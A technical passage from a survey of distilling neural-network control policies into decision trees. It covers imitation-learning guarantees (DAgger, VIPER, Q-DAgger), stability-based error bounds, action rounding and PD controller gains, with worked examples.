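In the first round the cloned tree drifts to the right, as before, and the teacher labels the offsets from its run, which range from 0 to 0.98. Suppose the retrained tree divides this range into leaves 0.1 wide, and each leaf outputs the teacher's action at its midpoint. The leaf from 0 to 0.1 then outputs −0.7 × 0.05 = −0.035. None of the data lie below 0, so the tree has no test there and this leaf also covers every negative offset.

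The new tree therefore starts by steering left. At y = 0 it outputs −0.035, which puts the vehicle at −0.035, where the same leaf steers left again. The offset follows

y = −0.175(1.2^t − 1),

and it passes −1 at step 11. The tree has learned to correct a drift to the right, and its correction causes a drift to the left that it has no data about.

The second round adds this leftward run to the data, which now cover both sides, and the leaf from −0.1 to 0 outputs +0.035. Between −1 and 1, every offset is within 0.05 of the middle of its leaf, so the tree's action differs from the teacher's by at most 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. The next offset is 0.5y + e, where y is the current offset and e is this difference, so the offset settles within 0.035/0.5 = 0.07 of the centre line.

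| Tree | Offsets in its training data | Run from the centre line |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 0 only | passes 1 at step 30 and 5 at step 38 |
| After round 1 | 0 to 0.98 | passes −1 at step 11 and would pass −5 at step 19 |
| After round 2 | −0.91 to 0.98 | settles within 0.07 |

The tree from round 1 had far better data than the clone but would have left the track in half the time. This is consistent with DAgger's theorem, which guarantees a good surrogate somewhere in the sequence but not in any particular round.

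The final tree performs well on the states it visits, which lie close to the centre. Its outermost leaf outputs −0.665, which can bring the vehicle back only from offsets below about 3.3. If a gust pushed the vehicle to 3.4, the teacher would bring it back, but under the tree's control it would slowly run off the track.

### Weighting mistakes by what they cost

DAgger counts every disagreement with the teacher equally, and its bound assumes that each one does the worst-case harm, u. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, show how this can mislead with the example of a car driving near the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the teacher steers straight ahead, which is very easy to copy. A surrogate that drives off the cliff at once will therefore agree with the teacher for nearly the whole run, and a method that counts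 only agreement may choose it.

Their alternative, AggreVaTe, learns the cost of each action. The surrogate drives until a randomly chosen moment, the algorithm tries an action, and the teacher drives from there to the end. The total cost from that moment on becomes the label for that state and action. The guarantee has the form T(ε_class + ε_regret) with no factor u, where ε_class measures the cost that the mistakes of the best policy in the class would add. But when the cost has to come from such a trial, each label requires a whole run.

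Many network teachers can supply the same information with a single evaluation. In reinforcement learning, Q(s, a) is the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following the teacher, and V(s) is the total from following the teacher throughout. The reward lost by taking action a is V(s) − Q(s, a). Bastani and colleagues prove that the sum of these losses over the surrogate's own run equals, on average, the difference in performance between surrogate and teacher.

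Their algorithm Q-DAgger is DAgger with a weight on each state. The weight is V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a) of any action, so it measures how much the worst possible mistake in that state would cost. The bound becomes

J(best surrogate) ≤ J(teacher) + Tε_w + a term that does not grow with T (up to logarithms),

where ε_w is the weighted error of the best policy in hindsight. The constant u is gone from the formula, although, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, an equivalent of it is still present inside ε_w. The gain comes when large weights are rare and the tree gets those states right. Suppose that T = 100, that a mistake costs 100 in critical states and 1 elsewhere, and that a tree errs on 2% of steps, none of them critical. DAgger's bound uses u = 100 and gives 200, more than the run can cost. The weighted bound gives 2. If half of the errors fell in critical states, the weighted bound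 would be 101 and equally useless.

VIPER adapts Q-DAgger to decision trees. It fits them with CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree from the top down, choosing at each node the single test that best separates the actions. VIPER leaves CART unchanged and trains it on a new set drawn from the pooled data, where each state's chance of selection is proportional to its weight. This changes which tests a small tree includes. If critical states make up one sample in a thousand and weigh 100 times as much as the others, they make up about 9% of the new set, so misclassifying them adds much more to the training loss. In Pong, VIPER's trees were roughly a tenth the size of DAgger's for the same score.

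Bastani and colleagues also construct a small problem in which the policy with fewer wrong actions performs worse. A corridor runs from position −10 to 10, and the start is in the middle. A side passage leads down from position −9 to a prize of 33, and position 10 holds a prize of, say, 32.5. The teacher walks left to −9 and goes down. One surrogate always walks left, so it disagrees with the teacher only at −9, where it misses the passage and ends with nothing. Another always walks right, disagrees with the teacher ten times and collects 32.5. The first surrogate looks ten times better if we count errors, but the V − Q losses of the actions each one takes total 33 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

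This example supports VIPER less than it seems to. The comparison weights each error by how much the surrogate's own action loses, but Q-DAgger and VIPER weight it by how much the worst action would lose. In the corridor, trying to go down where there is no passage ends the run, so the worst action loses the whole 33 at every position where either surrogate errs. The weights are therefore equal, and the surrogate that always walks left again does better on the weighted count, with one error to the other's ten. AggreVaTe would avoid this problem because it learns separately how much each action loses.

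The weights are also only as good as the Q values. Some training methods produce a teacher network that gives each action a probability but has no Q values, so Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability instead. This measures how much more likely the network is to choose one action than another, which need not match how harmful a mistake would be.

### Which surrogate the guarantee covers

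To use DAgger's guarantee, an engineer has to find the good surrogate by storing all N of them and testing each in closed loop, and these tests have sampling error. Ross and colleagues mention that picking one of the N surrogates at random before each run avoids this search. The same bound holds because the expected error of a random pick is the average error that the proof started from. But the engineer would then have to verify every tree in the sequence, including the one from round 1 that leaves the track at step 19.

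Many engineers keep the last surrogate, which has trained on the most data. Bagnell and colleagues give an intuition for why this might be safe. Each round adds a smaller fraction of the dataset, so the surrogate should eventually stop changing. Cheng and Boots (2018) show in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* that this depends on the problem. They study AggreVaTe, which includes DAgger as a special case, and define a stability constant θ as the ratio of how strongly a change in the surrogate alters the training problem, through the states it visits, to how sharply the loss curves. The last surrogate converges if θ is below 1, but in some problems it gets worse without limit if θ is above 1.

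The counterexample has only two steps. The state starts at 0, and the second state is θ times the first action. The teacher always outputs the current state, and the loss is the squared difference between the second action and the second state. The surrogate's output does not depend on the state, so it is the same number x at both steps, as it would be for a tree with no tests. The best choice is x = 0, which gives zero loss.

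With θ = 10 and a starting value of x = 1, the second state is 10, so the teacher's label is 10 and the next surrogate outputs 10. The next state is then 100, and the average of the labels 10 and 100 is 55. This gives a state of 550, and the average of all three labels is 220. The cost, 81x², therefore rises from 81 to about 3.9 million in three rounds of retraining. Each round makes up a smaller fraction of the data than the one before, but its labels are so much larger that they dominate the average. With θ = 0.5, x goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on towards 0.

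DAgger's theorem still holds here, since the first surrogate is the best of the sequence, but its guarantee is weak. No single number fits labels of 10, 100 and 550, so ε_N is very large even though the class contains a perfect policy.

Cheng and Boots analyse two ways to force convergence. The first is to let the teacher keep a fixed share of control in every round, but their proof requires that share to be (1 − 1/θ)^(1/T). With θ = 2 and T = 200, the teacher acts at 99.65% of steps, so the data would contain hardly any of the surrogate's own runs. The second, more practical way is to give permanent extra weight to data from the teacher's runs. This worsens the bound on the last policy by a constant factor, but the engineer can keep that policy without testing the others.

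All of these results, including DAgger's, concern expected cost. If T is 200, an expected extra cost of 1 could mean one bad step in every run, or one run in 200 that is bad at every step.

### Decision trees are not convex

The regret term vanishes only if the learner is no-regret, and the proof that follow-the-leader is no-regret assumes a strongly convex loss. Ross and colleagues' kart controller met this condition because it computed the steering as a weighted sum of pixel colours and its loss was the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track.

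A tree's loss is not convex. Moving a threshold doesn't change the error until the threshold crosses a data point, and then the error jumps. The average of two good trees, if it can be defined at all, may be a bad tree. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that, because of this non-convexity, no online learning algorithm has the guarantee that DAgger requires, and VIPER uses follow-the-leader as a heuristic. The theorem for Q-DAgger therefore does not cover the trees that VIPER produces.

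In *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, Li and Zhang (2022) prove that for any horizon of at least 3 steps, there are a plant, a teacher and a class of policies for which no method of choosing one policy from the class each round makes the regret vanish. Unlike in ordinary online learning, the examples in each round depend on the policy the learner chooses for that round, and the plant can be built so that every policy leads to the states it handles worst.

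The offset plant shows how this can happen. Suppose the teacher has two actions, a push of 0.3 to the left or to the right, and always pushes towards the centre, while the tree may contain no tests and so must always push the same way. A tree that always pushes right moves the vehicle to the right, where the teacher would push left at every later step. A tree that always pushes left has the opposite problem. Either tree is therefore wrong at every step after the first. In hindsight, one of the two agrees with the teacher on at least about half of the pooled states, so the regret stays near one half or higher however many rounds there are.

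Li and Zhang restore the guarantee with a policy that randomly draws a new member of the class at every step, using probabilities that the algorithm adjusts between rounds. For the vehicle, this amounts to a coin toss at each step, which is right half the time in any state. The regret disappears, but the vehicle still leaves the track because the coin toss does not depend on the offset. Low regret is therefore useful only if some policy in the class can perform the task.

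CART also departs from the theory because follow-the-leader requires the tree with the lowest error on the pooled data, and CART, which chooses one test at a time, may not find it. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, tested a task in which the right action depends on two inputs together and neither is informative alone. They compared VIPER with a solver that searches all trees of a given size for the one with the highest reward. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one 1, VIPER scored 0.34 and the solver's tree scored 1.00, so the size limit does not explain VIPER's low score.

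Lavington, Vaswani and Schmidt (2022) prove in *Improved Policy Optimization for Online Imitation Learning* that if the surrogate class contains the teacher, DAgger's total regret stays below a constant, so its average regret over N rounds falls as 1/N. Their proof requires the loss to be strongly convex only in the policy's outputs, not in its parameters. The result helps when the surrogate is a flexible model such as a large network, but a class of trees small enough to verify rarely contains the teacher.

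The uTε′ bound still applies, because it holds for any policy, however it was trained, and doesn't require convexity. Once a tree is trained, the engineer can estimate ε′ by running the tree, querying the network at every state it reaches and counting the disagreements. But without convexity, the engineer has no assurance before training that ε′ will be small.

### Trees that are too small

A no-regret learner can at best reduce the error to ε_N, the error of the best tree in the class on the pooled states. If the permitted trees are too small to copy the teacher on those states, more rounds do not help.

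The pooled data can make this worse, because they include runs by the teacher and every early surrogate. Vos and Verwer found a clear case in FrozenLake, a grid game in which a player on slippery ice tries to reach a goal without falling into holes. On a 12 × 12 grid, with trees of at most eight leaves, VIPER scored 0.19 and the directly optimised tree scored 0.68. The teacher's route often passed through the right-hand side of the grid, and VIPER used some of its leaves to copy the teacher's actions there. With the finished tree in control, the player never reached that side. It fell into holes on the left, where the tree had too few leaves to avoid them.

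Weighting by cost doesn't solve this, because the costs are calculated as if the teacher takes over. In their AggreVaTe paper, Ross and Bagnell describe a choice between two roads to the same goal, a short one with a cliff on either side and a longer, safe one. The teacher drives the short road without trouble, so its costs are lower there. If no policy in the class can stay on the short road, the surrogate will still choose it and eventually fall, even though the class contains policies that could drive the safe road. A small tree with a skilled network as its teacher has much the same problem.

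Direct optimisation avoids the problem by searching for the small tree that performs best, whether or not it resembles the teacher. Vos and Verwer's method did at least as well as VIPER on 11 of 13 small tasks, but it needs a complete model of the plant and slows down as the number of states grows. On tic-tac-toe, which has 2,424 states, it scored 0.43 to VIPER's 0.80 when the solver reached its two-hour limit. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that another direct method and VIPER performed about equally on average. VIPER's small trees were better at swinging up a pendulum but worse at swinging up a pole on a cart. So imitation is not always the wrong choice when the tree must be small.

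Foster, Block and Misra had shown that cloning can match interactive methods when the policy class contains the teacher, which left it unclear what is gained by querying the teacher on the surrogate's own states. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) argue that these queries can reduce how expressive the surrogate must be. For example, a teacher may choose between two equally good actions in an intricate pattern. Copying the pattern takes a complicated policy, but the Q values are simple to represent because they are the same for both actions.

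Their algorithm, OVI, needs a class that can represent the teacher's Q values, but not one that can represent its policy. They also prove that, under that assumption alone, any non-interactive method, which learns only from recorded teacher runs, needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or the complexity of the teacher's policy class. In tests with a teacher network 64 units wide and ten rounds of queries, OVI outperformed DAgger, and the gap was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the teacher's.

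OVI's policies are still hard to verify. Viano and colleagues train them one time step at a time, as in forward training, so that the states at each step depend only on policies that are already final. This again produces a separate policy for every step of the run. They also tested OVI with small networks, which are harder to verify than trees.

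## Proofs that measure distance: stability and exponential growth with continuous actions

The T²ε bound for cloning and the bound for DAgger both count the steps at which the surrogate chooses a different action from the teacher. That count is useless when the action is a real number, such as a steering angle or a motor torque. In the offset plant, a surrogate that applied −0.7001y instead of −0.7y would control the plant as well as the teacher, but its action would count as an error at every offset except 0.

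More data does not ensure an exact match. Simchowitz and colleagues consider a learner that sees n exact samples of a function on the interval from 0 to 1, where the function never changes faster than its input. The learner can get within about 1/n of the function on average, but in the worst case it has no chance of matching the function exactly at a new point. Log-loss, which gave the linear rate in T for discrete actions, fails for the same reason. As Cao and Xie note, a policy that spreads its probability smoothly over the real numbers gives zero probability to any single number.

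A proof for continuous actions has to measure how far the surrogate's action is from the teacher's and how the difference affects the plant. If an engineer counts an action as wrong only when it is off by more than, say, 0.01, smaller errors go uncounted, and in the offset plant an error of 0.001 was enough to put the vehicle off the track.

### A definition of stability

Control theorists describe what a plant does with small differences by comparing two runs. One run has states x and actions u, and the other has states x′ and actions u′. The plant has *exponential incremental input-to-state stability* if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that every pair of runs satisfies

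‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cρ^t ‖x_1 − x′_1‖ + Σ_{k=1}^{t} Cρ^{t−k} ‖u_k − u′_k‖.

The left side is the distance between the two states after t steps. The first term on the right is the distance between the starting states, multiplied by a factor that shrinks at every step, so the starting states matter less over time. The sum adds up the effects of the differences between the actions. A difference at step k has had t − k steps to fade, so recent differences count most. The constant C allows a difference to grow for a while before it fades. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.5, an action difference of size 1 contributes less than 0.001 to the distance ten steps later.

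If two runs start in the same state and their actions never differ by more than δ, the sum is a geometric series and the distance between them stays below Cδ/(1 − ρ), however long they last.

The same definition applies to a plant controlled by a policy, except that u is then an extra push added to the policy's action. The offset plant is unstable by itself, but with the teacher in control it is stable with C = 1 and ρ = 0.5. For a constant push of 0.001, the formula Cδ/(1 − ρ) gives the same limit of 0.002 as before.

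In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) compare this property to recoverability, since both limit the lasting harm of a mistake. They credit Tu and colleagues (2022) and Pfrommer and colleagues (2022) with proposing to study compounding error through stability.

### Why a stable teacher loop does not settle the matter

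Running the surrogate is equivalent to running the teacher and adding a disturbance to its action at each step, where the disturbance is the surrogate's action minus the teacher's. If the disturbance is at most δ in size at every state the surrogate reaches, and the teacher's loop is stable, the surrogate stays within Cδ/(1 − ρ) of the teacher's run. This is why the tree from DAgger's second round kept the vehicle within 0.07 of the centre.

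Cloning, however, makes the push small only at the teacher's states. Suppose that C = 1 and that the push is at most δ + Ld when the surrogate is a distance d from the teacher's run. The next distance is then at most

ρd + δ + Ld = (ρ + L)d + δ,

which stays bounded if ρ + L is below 1. The cloned tree in the offset plant had L = 0.7, because it did not respond to the offset at all, and the teacher's loop had ρ = 0.5. The sum is 1.2, the rate at which the vehicle drifted away even though the teacher's loop was stable.

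The gap between the surrogate's run and the teacher's can grow exponentially even when the plant is stable. Cao and Xie give a linear example in which the surrogate omits a small constant from the teacher's action. Suppose the plant is next x = 0.9x + u, the teacher plays 0.2x + 0.001, and the surrogate plays 0.2x. The surrogate's error is 0.001 at every state, but each step multiplies the gap between the two runs by 1.1 and adds another 0.001, so after 100 steps the gap is about 138. This growth is partly due to the teacher, whose feedback makes the stable plant unstable.

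A condition that does suffice is stability of the surrogate's own loop. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if this loop is stable and the surrogate's action changes at most L times as fast as the state, the extra cost is at most

(C/(1 − ρ)) × (2 + L) × (on-teacher error summed over the run),

where the error is now an average distance between actions, and the cost at each step may change no faster than the state and action do. With C = 1, ρ = 0.5 and L = 0.7, the factor is 5.4 at any horizon. The difficulty is making sure that the surrogate's loop is stable when the learner has nothing but recordings of the teacher.

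### Exponential growth in a stable plant

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that cloning can be unsafe even when the plant and the teacher's loop are both stable. They construct a family of plants and teachers that all satisfy both kinds of stability with the same C and ρ. The plants and teachers are deterministic and smooth, so neither their outputs nor the slopes of those outputs change abruptly. A learner can use n teacher runs to reduce the on-teacher error to the order of ε_n = n^(−s/k), where s and k are whole numbers that describe how hard the teacher's function is to learn.

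But for any learner that returns a smooth, deterministic surrogate, some member of the family makes the expected extra cost at least a constant times

min{1.05^T ε_n, 1/(ML²)}.

Here L limits how steeply the surrogate's action can change with the state, and M limits how sharply that slope can change. The growth factor 1.05^T is about 130 for a run of 100 steps and 17,000 for a run of 200. Collecting more data is a poor remedy because, if ε_n falls as 1/√n, offsetting the growth from 100 extra steps takes about 17,000 times as many runs.

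The theorem restricts the surrogate but not the method that produced it, so it also covers reinforcement learning from recorded data, even when the learner knows the cost function. Adding random noise to the surrogate's actions does not help if the noise is the same in every state. A companion theorem shows that, in the same family, the teacher's cost is always 0 while the surrogate's cost reaches the exponential level with at least a fixed probability, so the failures are not limited to rare runs.

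Simchowitz and colleagues also trained cloned networks on their construction. During training, the networks' error on held-out teacher data fell, but they performed worse when they controlled the plant themselves. Random actions did better than every learned policy tested, because the plant settles down if nothing systematically disturbs it.

### Two plants with the same teacher data

The proof relies on two plants that behave identically in every teacher run but need opposite corrections away from those runs. The state has two numbers, y and z, and the action has two, u and v. For one choice of the proof's parameter, the plants are as follows.

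| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Next y | 1.2y + 0.3z + u | −0.95y + 0.3z + u |
| Next z | −0.3y + 0.6z + v | 0.6z + v |
| Teacher's u | −1.2y − 0.3z | 0.95y − 0.3z |
| Teacher's v | 0.3y | 0 |

Both plants return to zero without control input. Under its own teacher, each plant follows next y = 0 and next z = 0.6z, so both closed loops are stable too.

If the recorded runs start with y = 0, both teachers play u = −0.3z and v = 0, so y stays 0 and the recordings from the two plants are the same. A surrogate that fits them must include the −0.3z term, but the recordings don't show how to respond when y is not 0. If the surrogate's action is u = ay − 0.3z, the next y is (1.2 + a)y in plant A and (−0.95 + a)y in plant B.

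| Surrogate's response a | y is multiplied by, in plant A | y is multiplied by, in plant B |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 (teacher A's response) | 0 | −2.15 |
| 0.95 (teacher B's response) | 2.15 | 0 |
| 0 (no response) | 1.2 | −0.95 |
| −0.125 (the best compromise) | 1.075 | −1.075 |

Plant A needs a value of a between −2.2 and −0.2, and plant B needs one between −0.05 and 1.95. The ranges don't overlap, so every choice makes at least one plant unstable. Plant A is stable when left alone only because a deviation in y changes z, which then pushes y back. The copied action −0.3z cancels that push, so a = 0 fails in plant A.

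A surrogate could avoid the danger by outputting u = 0 everywhere, but its error on the teacher's states would be 0.3z. A surrogate therefore cannot imitate the teacher and also be safe in both plants.

Nothing so far moves y away from 0, so the full construction starts half of the runs in a separate region. There, the teacher's action follows a complicated curve and brings the state exactly to zero in one step. A learner can estimate the curve only to within about ε_n, so its surrogate leaves a small nonzero y after that step. Even with the best compromise, an initial y of 0.001 grows to about 1.4 in 100 steps.

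The argument depends on smoothness because any smooth function is close to a straight line near y = 0, where a single number a can describe the response. A surrogate that jumps between responses can avoid exponential growth. Simchowitz and colleagues show this for a plant with a one-number state, next x = ±ρx + u, where ρ is above 1 and the sign is unknown. Their policy divides the possible sizes of x into bands and alternates between u = ρx and u = −ρx from one band to the next. The right response sends x to 0 in one step. The wrong one multiplies its size by 2ρ, but the bands are spaced so that x soon reaches one with the right response. For ρ = 1.1, the size of x never exceeds 4.84 times its starting value. Tossing a coin to choose the response at each step also tends to work, since every toss has an even chance of sending x to 0.

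### Unstable plants and spread-out data

These tricks stop working if the plant is unstable and has enough dimensions. For such plants, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the extra cost can be at least a constant times

min{2^T ε_n, 1},

even though the teacher's loop is stable and the on-teacher error can still be as small as ε_n. This bound applies to every learner that has only teacher runs. The surrogate may jump, act at random or remember the whole run so far. An error of one in a million doubles to about 1 in 20 steps.

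The theorem covers horizons T only up to ½e^(d/8), where d is the number of state variables, so a 200-step run requires at least 48 of them. With 14, it covers only two steps. Simchowitz and colleagues think that requiring d to grow as the logarithm of T is probably unavoidable, since a learner can avoid exponential error on the one-number plant. The result therefore does not show that cloning must fail exponentially on a cart-pole or a small drone, which have few state variables.

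They also prove a positive result. If the teacher's states are spread out enough at every step after the first, simple behavioural cloning avoids exponential growth even in an unstable plant. Being spread out means roughly that the states have a smooth probability density over a region with volume, and rarely fall near its edge. The teacher and surrogate must both be smooth, the teacher's loop must be stable, and the on-teacher error must already be small. The extra cost is then at most proportional to

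T × (C²/(1 − ρ)²) × (on-teacher error + √η),

where η is the chance of a state near the edge. The remaining factors depend on the number of dimensions and on how smooth the two policies are. Stability affects the bound strongly. For C = 1, the middle factor is 4 when ρ = 0.5 and 400 when ρ = 0.95.

In the two-plant example, recorded runs that included states with y on both sides of 0 would show whether the teacher's response was −1.2 or 0.95. A smooth surrogate that matched the teacher closely throughout such a region could not have the wrong slope in the middle. Random noise in the actions can produce this spread of states. Zhang and colleagues prove guarantees for deliberately adding noise while recording the teacher, and for action chunking, in which the surrogate commits to several actions at a time.

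### What the theorems mean for distillation

Simchowitz and colleagues write about robots that learn from demonstrations, so applying their results to distilled trees is an inference.

A tree with a constant action in each leaf is not smooth, because its action jumps at every threshold. No finite L describes it, and the cap 1/(ML²) in the stable-plant theorem shrinks to zero as L grows. The theorem therefore does not cover such trees, but that doesn't make them safe. The policy that avoided compounding error in the one-number plant had carefully placed jumps, whereas a tree-fitting algorithm puts jumps wherever they reduce error on the training data. The cloned tree in the offset plant had no jumps.

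The unstable-plant theorem does cover trees, because it places no restriction on the surrogate. But both lower bounds assume that the plant is unknown and that the learner can't query the teacher further. These assumptions need not apply to someone who has a simulator and the teacher network. In the two-plant example, querying the teacher once at y = 1 and z = 0 returns u = −1.2 or 0.95, which identifies the teacher. Simulating one step from the same state with no action gives a next y of 1.2 or −0.95, which identifies the plant.

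Simchowitz and colleagues point out that a learner that knew the plant, and knew that the teacher stabilised it, could avoid the problem by considering only surrogates that also stabilise it, though they add that the search might be very slow. A tree can also violate the definition of stability, which requires nearby runs to converge. Two states on either side of a threshold can be arbitrarily close and still receive quite different actions, which can push the runs apart. A more realistic aim is to keep the tree's action within some δ of the teacher's throughout a region around the teacher's runs, and then use the bound Cδ/(1 − ρ) for the teacher's loop. This works only if the bound is small enough to keep the tree's runs inside the region.

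The lower bounds are therefore strong evidence against distilling from teacher runs alone, but weak evidence against distilling with queries. They do not show that any particular number of queries is enough.

### Constant leaves as rounding

Even a tree trained on many queries must replace a continuous range of teacher actions with a short list of constants. Cao and Xie study the closest available problem, in which the learner rounds the teacher's actions to a finite set before imitating them. Some robot controllers round actions this way so they can use the same kind of network as a language model.

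The safest kind of rounding is *binning*, which divides the range of actions into intervals and moves every action by at most ε_q. For a teacher that acts partly at random, Cao and Xie bound the extra cost after N runs by the order of

T√(log|Π|/N) + T²ε_q,

where |Π| is again the number of policies in the learner's class. The first term is the usual price of limited data. The second is the price of rounding, and it grows with the square of the horizon, not exponentially.

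The guarantee has two main conditions. The plant must be stable by itself, under a definition of stability that allows random disturbances. The policies must also be smooth in a probabilistic sense, meaning that the chance of choosing different actions in two states is at most proportional to the distance between them. Under these conditions, rounding shifts the state by order ε_q. At each of the T steps, this shift creates a chance of the same order that the surrogate chooses a different action, and one such choice can increase the total loss by up to T.

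A deterministic teacher can't meet the smoothness condition unless its action is constant, because otherwise it takes slightly different actions in nearby states with certainty. Cao and Xie therefore use a relaxed version that ignores differences below a tolerance. Binning satisfies this version. If the teacher's action changes at most L times as fast as the state, the rounded actions in two states a distance r apart differ by at most Lr + 2ε_q. When L is small enough, the T² term then disappears, and the total effect of rounding is only of the order of T times the effect of a single rounding error. In a plant with C = 1, this requires L + ρ to be below 1, where ρ now describes the plant without a controller.

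Cao and Xie prove that any learner that uses only rounded data, and builds its rule for each step without looking at later steps, can face an extra cost of order T(1/N + ε_q). The part due to rounding, Tε_q, remains however much data the learner has.

### Small rounding error, bad closed loop

Other rounding schemes are tuned to the data, so their error is small on average over the teacher's states but can be large at particular actions. Cao and Xie give an example in which this goes badly. The plant moves from state x to Ax + Bu, and the teacher chooses the action u = arctan(x). The reward at each step is 1 minus the distance between the chosen action and arctan(x), and the starting state is drawn from a bell curve centered at 0. With A = 0.2 and B = 0.3, both the plant and the teacher's loop are stable, and the teacher roughly halves x each step once x is small.

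The rounding scheme moves each action by at most 0.001, except in three narrow ranges of states. The table gives one set of numbers that fits the construction.

| State x | Teacher's action | Rounded action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| within 0.0007 of 0 | about 0 | 0.0043 | about 0.0013 |
| 0.0008 to 0.0018 | about 0.001 | 1 | about 0.3003 |
| 0.3002 to 0.3004 | 0.29 | −0.194 | about 0.0018 |

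The teacher passes through the second range about once in each run that starts above 0, then settles near 0, where the rounding error is 0.0043. It rarely lands in the third range. Over a 200-step run, the error on the states the teacher visits averages about 0.007.

With the rounded policy in control, x also shrinks at first. It usually reaches one of the three ranges within about 15 steps, and then it jumps between about 0.002 and 0.3 for the rest of the run. The policy's actions there are off by 1 and 0.49 alternately, so the loss averages about 0.7 per step, roughly a hundred times the on-teacher error.

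This failure comes from the sharp jumps in the rounded policy, which violate the smoothness condition that both the spread-data result and the rounding bound require. Thin data is not the cause, since Cao and Xie assume unlimited teacher runs and the teacher's states have a positive density everywhere. Cao and Xie also give a version with small random disturbances in the plant, where the loss per step is still of the order of 1/|log ε_q|, far larger than ε_q.

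A regression tree can have the same weakness. Each leaf outputs the average of the teacher's actions over the training states there, so the average error can be low even if the leaf is far off at a few states. An engineer who wants the tree to behave like binning should check the largest difference within each leaf, over every state the leaf covers. The tree from DAgger's second round passes that check between offsets of −1 and 1 but fails in its two outermost leaves, which extend without limit. Cao and Xie's bound would not cover this tree anyway, because the offset plant is unstable by itself.

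### Matching the teacher's slope

*TaSIL* (Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) supplies the missing information with a different method, Taylor series imitation learning, which penalises differences between the two policies' derivatives as well as between their actions. The first derivative describes how the teacher's action would change if the state moved slightly, so a teacher run also provides information about states close to the ones it visited.

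In the offset plant, the teacher's action at y = 0 is 0, and its slope there is −0.7. A linear surrogate that matched both numbers would copy the teacher exactly, without any off-centre examples. In the two-plant example, the slope in y would distinguish teacher A from teacher B. This is consistent with the lower bounds because they assume the learner sees only states and actions.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that if the teacher's loop is incrementally stable, a small value of this extended loss on the teacher's runs guarantees a small imitation error on the surrogate's own runs. When the surrogate's class contains the teacher, the error falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of teacher runs. The number of derivatives the surrogate has to match depends on how robust the teacher is. In simulated robot tasks, adding the derivative penalty improved behavioural cloning, DAgger and DART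 (which adds noise to the teacher's actions). *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) builds on the method and assumes incremental stability only for pushes below a certain size.

A neural network's derivatives are easy to compute, so this method should suit distillation better than imitation of a person. But a surrogate tree with constant leaves has a slope of zero inside every leaf, so the penalty on the first derivative is the same wherever the thresholds are and can't guide the fitting algorithm. The penalty could help fit trees with a linear formula in each leaf. For constant leaves, the engineer can get much the same information by querying the network at a few states on either side of each teacher state and adding the outputs to the training data.

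### Low-level controller gains

On many robots, the policy does not set the motor torques directly. It outputs a target position, and a simple low-level controller computes the torque as

torque = K_p × (target − position) − K_d × speed + a correction for gravity.

The gain K_p sets how stiffly the controller pulls the joint towards the target, and K_d sets how strongly it damps the motion. This controller is part of the plant that the policy controls. Zhang and colleagues note that the controller often stabilizes the plant by itself. Changing the gains therefore changes how the plant responds to the surrogate's errors.

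Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, analyses this effect. The surrogate's error in the target enters the motion multiplied by K_p, so a stiffer joint follows the wrong target more forcefully. For a single joint with random errors of intensity σ², the long-run variance of its position error is

σ²K_p/(2K_d).

Doubling the stiffness doubles the variance, and doubling the damping halves it. Seo also bounds the chance that a run strays farther than r from the teacher's run. The bound depends on the validation loss (the squared error on held-out teacher data) multiplied by an amplification factor set by the gains. A surrogate with a lower validation loss can therefore have a worse bound if its gains give a larger factor.

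The joint failed in 1% of simulated runs with soft, heavily damped gains and in 75% with stiff, lightly damped ones. Each setting had 50,000 runs, with identical random action errors across settings. Seo then trained separate networks for a simulated robot arm that picks up a can, using the same teacher states for every setting. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Gains | Validation loss | Share of runs that failed |
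|---|---|---|
| Soft, heavily damped | 0.679 | 0% |
| Stiff, heavily damped | 0.382 | 1.3% |
| Soft, lightly damped | 0.714 | 21.3% |
| Stiff, lightly damped | 0.270 | 89.3% |

The setting with the lowest validation loss failed most often. Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, also found soft, heavily damped gains preferable across several manipulation tasks. To compare the settings fairly, they recorded each demonstration as torques and then calculated which targets would have produced those torques under each pair of gains. Stiff gains may make imitation look easy because, in their formula, the target equals the current position plus a term divided by K_p. When K_p is large, the target is close to the current position, which the network already has as an input.

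Soft gains are not best for everything. Bronars and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could succeed with any gains if they tuned its other settings to match. Combining stiff gains with heavy damping made it harder to transfer a policy from a simulator to a real robot.

Seo's failure bound has limits that matter for distilled trees. It approximates the motion as linear around the teacher's run, and it treats the surrogate's errors as independent from step to step and zero on average. A tree's errors are a fixed function of the state, so a joint that stays in one leaf can receive a similar error many times in a row. Seo acknowledges that covariate shift weakens the independence assumption and that the error term must then be larger to compensate. In closed loop, the assumption most in doubt is that the validation loss, plus a margin, covers the error on the surrogate's own runs.

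For a more direct measurement, Seo gave each trained network's action a brief extra pulse in the simulator, recorded the largest deviation that followed, and multiplied the square of that deviation by the network's error on states from its own runs. Ranking the four settings by this product gave the same order as ranking them by failure rate. An engineer with a simulator could run the same test on a distilled tree, although Seo recommends it only for ranking controllers, not for estimating how often one will fail.

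## Experiments with distilled trees, rules and programs

The proofs bound how much worse a surrogate can be than its teacher, but the bounds are often too loose to be useful for a particular tree. Experiments measure this gap directly by running teacher and surrogate on the same task and comparing their *return*, the total reward a policy collects in a run. A few experiments also report fidelity, and some of the surrogates in these performed badly despite high fidelity.

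### Rule lists for a lunar lander

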